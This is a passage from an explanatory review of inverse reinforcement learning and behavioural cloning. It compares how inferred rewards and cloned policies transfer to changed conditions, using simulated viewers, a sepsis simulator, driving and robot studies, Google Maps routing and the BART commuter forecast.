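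### Pooling many agents

A platform or transport authority usually has short records from many people rather than long records from one expert. Earlier work had tried to learn from such collections. Lantao Yu, Tianhe Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, used demonstrations of many tasks to infer the reward for a new task from a single demonstration. They then changed the dynamics but kept the goal the same. Their method requires training in a simulator.

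Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool fixed records instead. They assume that everyone in the population faces the same dynamics and that a few shared patterns can describe everyone's choices. For person $i$, the log-odds of action $a$ relative to a reference action are

$$\theta_i(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a),$$

where $\phi_1,\ldots,\phi_k$ are patterns common to everyone and the weights $w_{ij}$ describe the individual. A table with a row for each person and a column for each state and action then has rank at most $k$, so the method is called low-rank.

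Suppose that a viewer who likes both comedy and drama has log-odds halfway between those of a comedy fan and a drama fan, and that the analyst has learned this from states that all three visited. In another state, which the drama fan has never visited, the comedy fan's log-odds of clicking on a film are 1.0 and the mixed viewer's are 0.2. The drama fan's log-odds there must be $2\times0.2-1.0=-0.6$. The analyst can infer this without assuming that everyone has the same taste.

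This works badly if the people who visited the state are too similar. If the mixed viewer were nine parts comedy fan and one part drama fan, the estimate would be ten times the mixed viewer's log-odds minus nine times the comedy fan's. If those two figures had independent sampling errors of equal size, the estimate's error would be 13.5 times as large as either one, compared with 2.2 times in the first case. If only comedy fans had visited the state, the records would contain no information about the drama fan's choices there.

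Tran and colleagues' guarantee depends on the same condition, that the people who visit each state together represent all the shared patterns, though no single person has to visit every state. To check that variety matters as well as the number of records, the researchers deleted records in certain states from the people who contributed most to one pattern. In control states, they deleted the same number of records without targeting that pattern. As they deleted more, the error in the targeted pattern grew steadily relative to the controls, while the other patterns changed much less.

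The full method has four steps:

1. Fit the shared patterns and individual weights to everyone's choices by penalised maximum likelihood.
2. Assume that the rewards of the available actions average zero in every state, and use this to convert each shared pattern into a reward.
3. Combine these rewards using each person's weights.
4. Solve each person's decision problem under the new dynamics.

The first step is a form of behavioural cloning with shared structure. The assumption in the second step serves the same purpose as an anchor action. Tran and colleagues save computation by converting only the $k$ patterns. This is an approximation, because turning log-odds into probabilities adds a separate term for each person. With 128 people, the method was 4 to 13 times as fast as GenPQR, a 2025 method that makes the same kind of conversion for one person at a time.

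### Viewers who run out of their favourite topic

Tran and colleagues tested transfer in RecSim, a simulated recommendation service. At each step, a viewer sees ten items on four topics and either clicks on one or skips them all. The state records how many times the viewer has clicked on each topic. Each count can take nine values, so there are $9^4=6{,}561$ states. A click is worth the item's quality multiplied by the viewer's taste for its topic. Each topic has a limit between five and eight clicks, after which it has no appeal for the rest of the session.

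Four of the eight viewers had a single favourite topic, and the other four divided their interest equally between two. The experimenters computed each viewer's soft-optimal policy exactly. The policies had little noise, so viewers mostly clicked on their favourite topics and rarely reached states with many clicks on other topics. Those states had nonzero probability, but a finite log could easily omit them.

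After learning, the experimenters made each viewer's preferred topic less and less likely to appear. This changed the dynamics and pushed the viewer towards the omitted states. They then compared each method's return with the best possible return under the viewer's true reward. The return includes the entropy bonus, so for a learned policy $\hat\pi$ its shortfall also measures the error in predicted behaviour:

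$$(1-\beta)\left[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\right]=\sum_s d_{\hat\pi}(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\right).$$

$J$ is now a return to maximise, and $\pi^*$ is the viewer's correct policy after the change.

Before the change, cloning and IQ-Learn were competitive with the pooled method. As the preferred topic disappeared, the clone's return fell, and the reward-based methods that did not pool records across viewers also failed. For each additional 10 per cent of visits that fell in states missing from a viewer's own log, IQ-Learn lost 17.1 percentage points of the best possible return and GenPQR lost 17.6. The pooled method gained 2.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 3.2 to a gain of 8.3.

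IQ-Learn and GenPQR both inferred rewards and planned with the correct new dynamics, but their performance fell as viewers moved into unfamiliar states. This is direct evidence against the claim that inferring a reward avoids extrapolation errors. The pooled method maintained its performance because it had records of those states from other viewers.

Another experiment measured the correlation between estimated and true rewards in states that other viewers had visited but the viewer in question had not. With 128 viewers and 500 recorded decisions each, the correlations were 0.78 for the pooled method, 0.18 for GenPQR and 0.12 for IQ-Learn. Sorting the viewers into four groups with similar choices gave 0.35. Correlation can overstate how useful an estimated reward is, because it ignores scale. If the analyst doubles both of the driver's payoffs, their correlation with the true payoffs is still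 perfect. But if the analyst also counts the extra toll at twice its true value, the driver's predicted highway share after the toll rise falls from 23 to 8 per cent.

RecSim suited the pooled method because the viewers' rewards were mixtures of four tastes and the method used four patterns. Even so, mixtures of rewards do not guarantee equally simple mixtures of log-odds, because people plan ahead. When the experimenters gave the method fewer patterns, its accuracy declined gradually. A real population could contain people with rare tastes that nobody else's records help to estimate.

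Tran and colleagues chose RecSim partly because it was difficult for methods that learn from one viewer at a time. They did not report transfer results for their other two environments, a set of rooms to explore and a motorway, because plausible changes in dynamics did not push agents clearly beyond the recorded states. In those environments, ordinary trajectories already exposed the learner to everything that affected the reward. The 17-point loss is therefore evidence of what can happen when a change leads to unfamiliar states, and the loss may be much smaller after other changes.

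### Coupled transfer in a sepsis simulator

The usual way to use an inferred reward is to estimate it in the old environment, hold it fixed, and plan with it in the new one. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this modular transfer and point out that planning can magnify estimation errors.

Their simulation uses a discount factor of 0.95 in the old environment and 0.975 in the new one. Suppose the estimated values miss the old environment's anchor equation by up to 0.01 in each state. Accumulated over future periods, these errors can make the long-run values wrong by up to $0.01/0.05=0.2$, and the rewards by up to about 0.4. In the new environment, a persistent reward error of 0.4 can make the long-run values wrong by $0.4/0.025=16$. Most errors will be far smaller than this worst case, but even a small leftover error can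 matter.

Coupled transfer estimates both environments together. Let $b_1$ be the amount by which the current estimates miss the old environment's equations, and $b_2$ the amount by which they miss the new environment's. Near the solution, the coupled estimator in effect sets the following corrected error to zero:

$$b_2+(I-\Pi)(I-\beta_1P_1^{\mu})^{-1}b_1.$$

The inverse matrix converts the leftover $b_1$ into the error it causes in the old long-run values. $P_1^{\mu}$ contains the old transition probabilities when the agent takes the anchor action in the next period. $I-\Pi$ subtracts the anchor action's value from the value of every action.

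Coupling can correct an incomplete solution of the estimated equations, but it doesn't correct errors in the equations themselves. Suppose that the correct value solves $x=2+0.95x$, so $x=40$, but the program stops at 39. The program can calculate that the right-hand side exceeds the left by 0.05, and dividing by $1-0.95$ gives the missing 1. But if an unrepresentative log led the analyst to write 2.1 instead of 2, the correction would lead to 42.

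Hao and colleagues tested this with a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their version has 128 patient states and eight actions, the combinations of giving or withholding antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. They built a soft-optimal expert from the simulator's rewards for good and bad outcomes, and used no treatment as the anchor. They then altered the transition probabilities to create the new environment. The total variation distance between the old and new probabilities, the share of probability that moves from some next states to others, averaged 1.5 per cent and never exceeded 2.6 per cent.

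The learner had 2,500 episodes of expert treatment and 25,000 episodes from the new environment, each 20 steps long. Coupled-Offset, one of the three methods compared in the table, starts from the modular solution and adjusts the two environments together. Temperature is the scale of the noise in the new choice rule. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the transferred reward, so lower figures are better in all three results columns.

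| Temperature | Method | Squared error in state values | Squared error in rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Modular | 83.38 | 5.63 | 0.171 |
| 0.05 | Coupled-Offset | 6.42 | 18.62 | 0.168 |
| 0.05 | Coupled | 6.74 | 4.76 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | Modular | 72.77 | 5.63 | 0.0595 |
| 0.2 | Coupled-Offset | 5.01 | 17.31 | 0.0571 |
| 0.2 | Coupled | 6.33 | 4.77 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | Modular | 22.60 | 5.63 | 0.0554 |
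| 0.4 | Coupled-Offset | 2.68 | 17.42 | 0.0547 |
| 0.4 | Coupled | 2.87 | 4.80 | 0.0546 |

At the lowest temperature, coupling reduced the squared error in state values by 92 per cent but regret by less than 2 per cent. Choices depend on differences between action values, so an error that affects every action in a state equally does not change the choices. If an analyst overestimated the values of both of the driver's roads by 9, the squared value error would be 81, but the predicted highway share would still be correct. Hao and colleagues found that nearly all of the state-value error came from errors in the values of the chosen actions, and that differences between the learned and best policies accounted for only about 0.016 with each method.

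Coupling is therefore more useful for estimating how well off patients would be than for predicting or choosing their treatment. The results for Coupled-Offset also show that a method can estimate values better in a particular new environment without estimating rewards better. The squared error of its rewards was more than three times that of the modular method, but its state values were far more accurate.

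Coupling helped most when expert data were scarce, and it still helped when transition probabilities changed by an average of 8.8 per cent. Coupling may matter less for small problems. The source equation is linear and has only 1,024 unknowns, one for each state-action pair. If the log covers the anchor action well enough, an analyst could solve the equation directly, leaving almost no error for coupling to remove.

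Hao and colleagues did not include a cloned policy, even in the additional experiments in their appendix, so their results show which way of transferring a reward is more accurate, but not whether transferring a reward works better than copying the expert. The omission matters because a clone might have performed well under such a small change in dynamics.

Adding a clone would not be enough to make the experiment a test of predicting the expert, because the new choice rule is much less random than the expert's. Its temperature is at most 0.4, in units where the expert's is 1. Less randomness suits a hospital that wants a good treatment policy, but a forecast of the same doctor's behaviour would normally keep the randomness the same.

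Another problem is that Hao and colleagues infer a reward for each state and treatment under the old dynamics and keep it fixed under the new ones. Outcomes in the simulator depend on the patient's next state, so a doctor who cared about outcomes would value each treatment differently once the transition probabilities changed. An analyst who treated the highway's total value to the driver as a fixed payoff would make the same mistake, and would predict no response to the roadworks. The changes in the main sepsis experiment are small enough that the expected outcome reward moves by at most about 0.05 per step, but larger changes would make the problem worse.

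### The limits of simulated experts

The table compares the demonstrators and the information available to the learners.

| Study | Demonstrator | Restriction on the reward | Learner's knowledge of the new dynamics | Cloned policy tested after the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Program trained on the true reward | Depends only on the state | Practice in the new environment | No, but they tested GAIL's policy |
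| Wu and Choudhury | Perfect path through a tree | None needed for the comparison | Practice in the new environment | Yes |
| Tran and colleagues | Exact soft-optimal viewers | Averages zero over actions | Known exactly | Yes |
| Hao and colleagues | Exact soft-optimal expert | Known reward for no treatment | 25,000 sampled episodes | No |

In the studies by Tran and Hao and their colleagues, the demonstrators followed the softmax choice rule that the methods assumed. Rawat and Rust explain that reinforcement learning researchers add an entropy bonus partly to make a program keep trying every action while it learns. A simulated expert with this bonus makes softmax choices by construction, so a method's success with such an expert is not evidence that people choose the same way.

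The experimenters also supplied the normalisation that selects one reward from the many that fit the same choices. Hao and colleagues set the reward for no treatment using the simulator's own outcome rewards. Tran and colleagues expressed the true rewards in the zero-average form that their method assumes. With real viewers, nobody knows the right normalisation. A viewer who is tired of every topic probably gets less from the average recommendation than one who has just started watching. Assuming an average of zero for both would then add a shaping error, which could distort the forecast once the dynamics change.

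The experiments also give the learner more knowledge of the new environment than an analyst forecasting an untried policy would have. Practice or a large sample from the new environment is realistic for a robot that can train before it goes to work, but the analyst has neither. Tran and colleagues require neither, but they give the learner the exact new dynamics, which an analyst would have to estimate.

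These simulations also assume that the agent understands the new environment at once. If only half the drivers had heard about the roadworks, the overall highway share would be 36.0 per cent, midway between the clone's forecast and that of the correctly re-solved model. If fewer than half had heard, the clone's forecast would be closer.

Fu and colleagues judged success by the new policy's score. But a policy can do well on someone's behalf and still be poor at predicting what they would do themselves.

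Simulations could test some of these weaknesses directly by giving the simulated viewers limited attention, a different discount factor or outdated beliefs, and measuring how soon a re-solved model loses its advantage over a clone. The transfer tests in these four studies did not do this. Tran and colleagues used synthetic environments because they needed to know the true rewards, and they say validation on real behaviour is still open.

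## Tests on robots, cars and route recommendations

The simulated viewers and doctors followed rewards that the experimenters had written down. Researchers can't look up a human driver's reward, so those who work with cars, robots and navigation apps judge their methods by collisions, finished tasks or how often a suggested route matches the one a person drove. Most of their tests measure whether a policy can do the demonstrator's job rather than whether it predicts what the demonstrator would do after a change.

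One of the first driving systems trained by behavioural cloning was ALVINN, a neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its developers first trained it by showing it 1,200 artificial road images 30 to 40 times each. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* then described how it could learn to handle a new situation after watching a person drive for less than five minutes.

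A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back to it. Pomerleau used his knowledge of cameras and steering to create these examples for ALVINN in software. He shifted the camera image sideways, so that the van appeared off-centre, and paired the shifted image with a steering direction that would bring the van back. DAgger instead relies on the demonstrator for recovery examples.

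### Copying the wrong signal

A clone can also predict the demonstrator's actions from a signal that did not cause them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car in which braking turns on a dashboard light. A clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on.

Suppose a driver brakes 10 per cent of the time, in spells that last 20 video frames on average. A clone that brakes only when the brake light is already on makes two mistakes in every 200 frames, one at the start of each spell and one just after it ends. It scores 99 per cent on held-out demonstrations. On the road it never brakes, because the light stays off until the clone brakes.

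This is a form of learner-induced shift. The light is a good guide to what the driver is doing while she is in control, but once the clone takes over, it shows only what the clone did a moment ago. With unlimited records and a flexible enough network, the clone would find the right rule, because some frames show a pedestrian stepping out while the light is still off. But such frames are rare, so they contribute little to the training loss.

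De Haan and colleagues tested for this problem in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by letting some clones see the previous action, which was shown in the games as a symbol on the screen. All the clones had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted the demonstrator better but played worse.

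The same pattern appeared in an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained clones to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not. But when driving, it covered about half the distance, had roughly twice as many collisions, and needed a person to intervene 2.9 times on average, compared with 1.3 for the other clone.

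A clone given several past frames can often infer what the demonstrator just did, even without a dashboard light to indicate it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the copycat problem and proposed a remedy that uses only recorded demonstrations.

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed needs more than recordings:

1. Train one network to imitate the demonstrator from any subset of the inputs, by hiding a random selection of them during training.
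2. Run the policy with different subsets and record the total reward from each run. Alternatively, ask the demonstrator what to do in the states where the subsets disagree most.
3. Estimate which inputs improve the result, and keep only those.

On the simulated hopping robot, the method took tens of runs, while GAIL needed about 1,500 to do as well. In the Atari games, asking the demonstrator did not work, and the method could identify the right inputs only by using the total reward. The game supplied that reward, so the method did not have to infer it.

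In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which each demonstration starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. The method requires neither a reward nor further answers from the demonstrator. Under their assumptions, it never hides an input that influences the demonstrator. They illustrate it on two simple simulated systems, a balancing pole and a reaching arm.

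### More driving data, worse driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, looked for such problems in the realistic driving simulator CARLA. Their demonstrator was a program that had access to the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians. The clone received only a camera image, its own speed and an instruction such as "turn right". It trained on 10 hours of driving in one town. Each test, called NoCrash, consisted of 25 trips that the clone had to complete within a time limit and without a collision. The table shows how often it succeeded.

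| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The clone drove well on empty streets, even when the streets and weather were new to it. It drove much worse in traffic, even in the town where it had trained. Other vehicles and pedestrians create many more combinations of positions and speeds, so the clone was more likely to encounter one that was rare in its training data.

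Codevilla and colleagues compared clones trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the 10-hour clone did best in most conditions. They attribute this partly to the inertia problem, in which a clone stops and fails to start again. A car waiting at a red light usually stays still from one frame to the next, so a clone can learn not to accelerate when its speed is low. The share of trips that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, because the extra hours added many ordinary moments but not much variety.

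They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which made it more likely to stop or go based on visual cues. In the new town without traffic, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent, but some cars still got stuck.

Clones with the same data and design could also behave very differently when only the random numbers used in training changed. In dense traffic, one crashed into other vehicles more often, while another stopped so much that it ran out of time. A single clone's failures are therefore weak evidence about a method, and a forecast of human behaviour from a single clone may be unreliable for the same reason.

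### Waymo's hand-written reward

Researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo tried to improve a clone by telling it explicitly what to avoid. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, which they divided into 10-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_t\beta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

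The first term comes from practice in a simulator. The second is the usual cloning objective, weighted by $\lambda$. The researchers wrote the reward $r$ by hand. It penalises the car for coming within 1 metre of another object or the edge of the road, and the penalty grows as the car gets closer.

They compared BC-SAC with cloning alone, MGAIL (a relative of GAIL that trains in the simulator without a reward) and SAC (which learns from the reward without demonstrations). A classifier ranked the segments by difficulty, meaning how likely Waymo's planning software was to have a collision or near miss. The table shows the percentage of test segments in which each policy hit something or left the road, after training on the most difficult 10 per cent of segments. Progress is the distance covered as a share of the human driver's, over all segments.

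| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than MGAIL and 55 per cent less often than the clone. Practice alone could explain about half of the improvement over cloning, since MGAIL also practised but had no reward. Across all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC and covered more distance.

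The choice of training data mattered at least as much as the reward. A clone trained on the full set of segments failed in 9.74 per cent of the hardest ones. Concentrating the training on difficult examples reduced failures by about 4 percentage points, and adding practice and a reward reduced them by a further 3.

Other cars in the simulator repeated their recorded movements, whatever the policy did. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of each method. Fifteen of BC-SAC's and six of MGAIL's were collisions in which the policy's car left the original path and a replayed car then hit it. A real driver might have braked, so the simulator may exaggerate some of BC-SAC's failures. It also cannot show how people would respond to an unusual manoeuvre.

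The experiment leaves the rules of the road and the car's physics unchanged, so it tests how well a policy handles rare situations. A simple reward was enough because crashes are bad for almost any driver. BC-SAC still had to learn about traffic lights from the demonstrations because the reward did not cover them. Some of its failures came from breaking traffic rules.

### Causes missing from the records

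The dashboard clone received the information it needed but relied on the wrong part of it. Cloning can also fail, even with unlimited data, because of unobserved confounding, which means that the records leave out something that affected both the demonstrator's action and its outcome.

Suppose a road is icy on half of all mornings. A driver feels the ice through the steering wheel and always slows down, but she drives fast when the road is dry. The camera cannot detect the ice, so even with unlimited footage, a clone learns to drive slowly exactly as often as she does, but on random mornings. It therefore drives fast on ice on a quarter of all mornings.

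Planning with a reward could do worse than cloning. In the log, fast driving never leads to a skid, because the driver drove fast only on dry roads. A program that estimated the effects of speed from this log and was rewarded for saving time without skidding would drive fast every morning, so it would drive fast on ice twice as often as the clone. The private shocks in a DDC model do not cover this case, because they normally affect only the agent's payoff, whereas ice also affects what happens next.

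*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats this problem with causal diagrams, which show how variables influence one another. It gives a condition on the diagram that determines when a clone can match the expert's performance despite unobserved causes. It also shows how inverse reinforcement learning can produce a policy that consistently outperforms the expert, if the analyst already knows something about the form of the reward.

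A demonstrator's memory can also be a hidden cause, and may partly explain why action chunking (open-loop execution) often helps robots. In theory, chunking can stop errors from compounding. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested whether that is the main reason it helps in practice.

Their alternative explanation is that most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while a human operator remembers what she has been doing. Suppose she always pauses for 16 steps before gripping an object. Every frame during the pause looks the same, so at best the policy can end the pause with probability 1/16 at each step. About 5 per cent of its pauses will then last more than three times as long as hers. Once the policy has planned a sequence of actions that includes the grip, it can avoid hesitating again by carrying out the whole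 sequence.

Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, such as screwing a leg onto a table. Each policy planned 15 actions from two frames and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before receiving new frames. An intermediate number worked best with human demonstrations, but one action at a time worked best when the demonstrations came from programs whose actions depended only on information available to the policy. When the researchers added hidden pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the program for the table task, longer sequences again worked better.

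They then tested the compounding-error explanation directly with expert corrections on the table task:

1. Train a policy on 200 demonstrations and run it.
2. For each failed attempt, find the point at which an expert should have stepped in, and reset the simulation to it.
3. Record the expert completing the task from there.
4. Add 40 such corrections to the data, retrain, and repeat for three rounds.

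If policies need long sequences mainly because errors compound, corrections should reduce that need by teaching the policy how to recover. With corrections, the best sequence length did not noticeably change for policies that imitated the program with hidden pauses and plans, and became slightly shorter for policies that imitated the program without them.

Compounding errors had a clearer effect when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, a policy did best when it carried out four actions at a time, even if the demonstrator had no hidden memory. The best number of actions changed little between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations.

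The corrections came from one simulated task and contained the same hidden pauses as the original demonstrations. The policy could learn from them how to recover from a missed insertion, but not when to end a pause. The results therefore show that corrections cannot replace missing information, and are compatible with the theory that chunking also limits compounding errors.

Giving the policy a longer history addresses the missing information more directly. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two tasks with real two-armed robots, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

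| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions at a time | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Paper | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

In both tasks, the policy with the short history did best with long sequences, and the policy with the longer history did best with short ones. It is less certain that the longer history improves the best achievable result, because the best success rates in the paper task, 85 and 80 per cent, differ by a single success.

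De Haan and colleagues found that more history can make a clone worse, but here it helped. A history contains misleading clues about the previous action and useful clues about what the demonstrator remembers. Which has the larger effect depends on the task, the network and the amount of data. With 200 demonstrations from the program with hidden memory, policies that saw many frames still did poorly when they carried out fewer than four actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations, they reached 93.2 per cent success, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best policy that saw two frames. On the real robots, increasing the history from 8 to 12 frames lowered the best success rate in both tasks.

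### New objects and new hardware

Many recent robot policies combine demonstrations with models already trained on large collections of images and text. This can help a robot recognise an object that no demonstrator handled. But Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, that a robot can recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it. Even video of people handling objects is not enough on its own, because the robot still needs data that connect what it sees with its own movements.

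A new object or room gives the policy unfamiliar inputs. A new arm also changes the dynamics, so the same command has a different effect. Suppose a policy controls a straight arm by choosing its shoulder angle. If the arm is 60 centimetres long instead of 50, the same angle puts the hand 10 centimetres too far out. If the policy instead chooses a position for the hand, separate control software can calculate a suitable angle for the new arm. The policy may then work without retraining, as long as the new arm can reach that position.

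In this case the transfer depends on how engineers defined the actions and requires no inferred reward. Defining actions this way would not help with a change like that in the ant experiment, where the disabled robot had to move differently. Gao and colleagues add that tasks, surroundings and bodies often change together, which makes it hard to tell what the robot needs to relearn. They still count generalisation among the field's fundamental challenges.

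### An inferred reward in Google Maps

The remedies so far rely on better data, corrections, longer histories or a hand-written reward. Google Maps uses an inferred reward. Rawat and Rust call this the largest published real-world application of IRL, and cite it to argue that inferred rewards can guide behaviour in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) treat each road segment as a state and each turn as an action. Their network has about 200 million states. The reward for a segment depends on features such as its expected travel time, length, surface and speed limit. The largest model also has a separate number for each segment, and these numbers make up most of its 360 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 110 million trips. The app can then search for the route with the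 highest total reward.

They measured how often this route exactly matched the one a traveller had taken in a separate set of 10 million trips. Worldwide, the match rate for car trips rose from 42.8 per cent with a hand-tuned formula to 49.6 per cent with the inferred reward, a relative improvement of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested only in a smaller set of cities, the relative improvement was 24.1 per cent. The often-quoted gain of 16 to 24 per cent in "route quality" comes from these two figures, which do not measure time saved or travellers' satisfaction. The average overlap between suggested and actual car routes rose by less, from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent.

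All the trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, so their routes probably reflect the app's earlier suggestions as well as their own preferences. A reward that predicts these routes well may therefore partly describe how the app used to choose routes.

The next table shows how the form of the reward affected the match rate in nine test cities.

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Cars | Two-wheelers |
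|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned formula | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear function of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Network plus a number for each segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, about half of the improvement over the hand-tuned formula came from adding the segment numbers, which can compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map labelled a road as private because of a gate that never closes, which sent people on a long detour. The model learned a large positive number for that segment to offset the error. Such a number is useful while the map stays the same, but it does not describe a general preference, so it can't help predict whether people would use a new road. If someone corrected the label, the model would overrate the segment until it was retrained.

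The assumed choice rule mattered much less. With the largest reward model, the match rate for cars was 49.9 per cent if simulated travellers chose randomly only at the next turn and then followed the best route, 50.1 per cent if they considered every possible route, and 50.3 per cent with a compromise that looked 10 turns ahead. Data on trips like these give little basis for choosing between the rules, though the rules could give different forecasts after a change to the network.

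The reward transfers to new destinations. Each destination creates a slightly different decision problem, but the same segment rewards serve all of them. A table of rewards needs one number for each segment and turn, whereas a table of policies needs a separate set of numbers for every destination. This is a practical advantage of inferring a reward, and it partly supports Rawat and Rust's argument. But Barnes and colleagues did not compare the reward with a cloned policy, which they considered too slow to run for every request.

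They also did not test a road closure or a price change. To forecast the effect of a closure, the app could remove the segment and search again. Recorded choices are enough to predict how people respond to losing an option if everything else stays the same, but closing a busy road would slow traffic on others. If tolls had never varied, an analyst could not convert a new toll into units of reward, because each segment's number would combine the effect of the old toll with that of everything else about the road.

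In one example from Syracuse, the model learned to send people along a segment that is occasionally closed, since it is usually open and the alternative is a slow route through back roads and car parks. That choice reflects average conditions over the recorded trips. To test whether the inferred reward predicts what people do when the road is closed, one would have to remove the segment from the model, forecast the detours, and compare this forecast and a behavioural clone's with the routes people took on a day when it was closed.

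## Field evidence on people facing new policies

Economists have run tests like that since the 1970s. They fit a model of preferences to data from before a policy change, or from people the policy has not reached, and compare the model's forecast with what people do under the policy. There are few such tests because they require good records from both sides of a clear change.

### Commuters and a new railway

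In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden was developing the logit models on which DDC later built. He wanted to test them on a form of transport that nobody had yet used, and Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco, was about to open. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalls that the official forecast for BART's share of trips to work was about 15 per cent. His team's model predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART initially forecast 258,500 riders for 1975, but the actual number was 131,400.

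The fuller results are less favourable. In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, Train (1977) fitted a softmax model to 771 workers surveyed before BART opened. The value of each way of getting to work was a weighted sum of features such as cost, waiting time and walking time. A minute of walking, for instance, put people off as much as 2.7 minutes on a bus.

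To add BART, Train calculated its travel times and costs, but he also needed a number for everything the features left out, such as comfort and safety. He assumed that BART was like a bus in these respects when both were reached the same way, either on foot or by car. He then predicted the choices of a second sample of workers, surveyed after BART opened.

| Way of getting to work | Share before BART | Predicted share with BART | Actual share with BART |
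|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.6% | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 23.1% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 17.4% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Bus, reached by car | 3.9% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | – | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus | – | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | – | 3.9% | 5.2% |

The model predicted that BART would carry 12.3 per cent of trips in total, but the actual figure was 6.8 per cent. The error came from the prediction that 7.5 per cent of workers would walk to a station, when only four people in a sample of about 635 did.

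McFadden's 6.3 and 6.2 per cent match a second comparison in Train's paper, which leaves out those four people and removes walking to BART from everyone else's options. Under the softmax rule this is a fair test of the rest of the model, because removing an option does not change the ratios between the probabilities of the others. But nobody could have known before BART opened which option to leave out. The full prediction was closer to the official 15 per cent than to the outcome. McFadden says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", since it overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much they would use buses once BART was running.

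Train considered three explanations for the error. One was that the softmax rule assumes each option has its own independent shock, so a new option takes the same proportion of users from each of the old ones. Suppose a commuter drives 60 per cent of the time and takes the bus 40 per cent, and a rail service opens that is just as good as the bus. The rule predicts that she will drive 43 per cent of the time and use public transport 57 per cent. If she sees the rail service as just another bus, she should still drive 60 per cent of the time. Train tried two models in which people first choose between driving alone, carpooling and public transport. These overpredicted public transport use by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the original model, so this problem explains only part of the error.

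The second explanation is that walking to BART had some drawback that no earlier option shared. Train found support for this when he refitted the model to the later sample, where the option was significantly less attractive than its measured features implied. The drawback would have to be about as bad as an extra half-hour or more of walking per round trip to bring the prediction down from 7.5 to 0.6 per cent. The old records could not have revealed it, because walking to BART was not a suitable mixture of existing options, and past choices determine the demand for a new option only when it is.

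The third was a mistake in the data. The project's computer model of the 1975 bus network came from a plan for 1980 that included many extra bus lines. The researchers removed the extra lines but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining stops, which made buses look more convenient than they were. Train thought this accounted for much of the remaining error, though he called his conclusions tentative.

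A forecast of no change in public transport use would have been more accurate than the model's. Before BART, 21.3 per cent of the sample used public transport. The model predicted a rise to 25.9 per cent, but the share in the second sample was 18.9 per cent. However, a no-change forecast would have given no estimate for BART itself, and the two samples may have differed in other ways.

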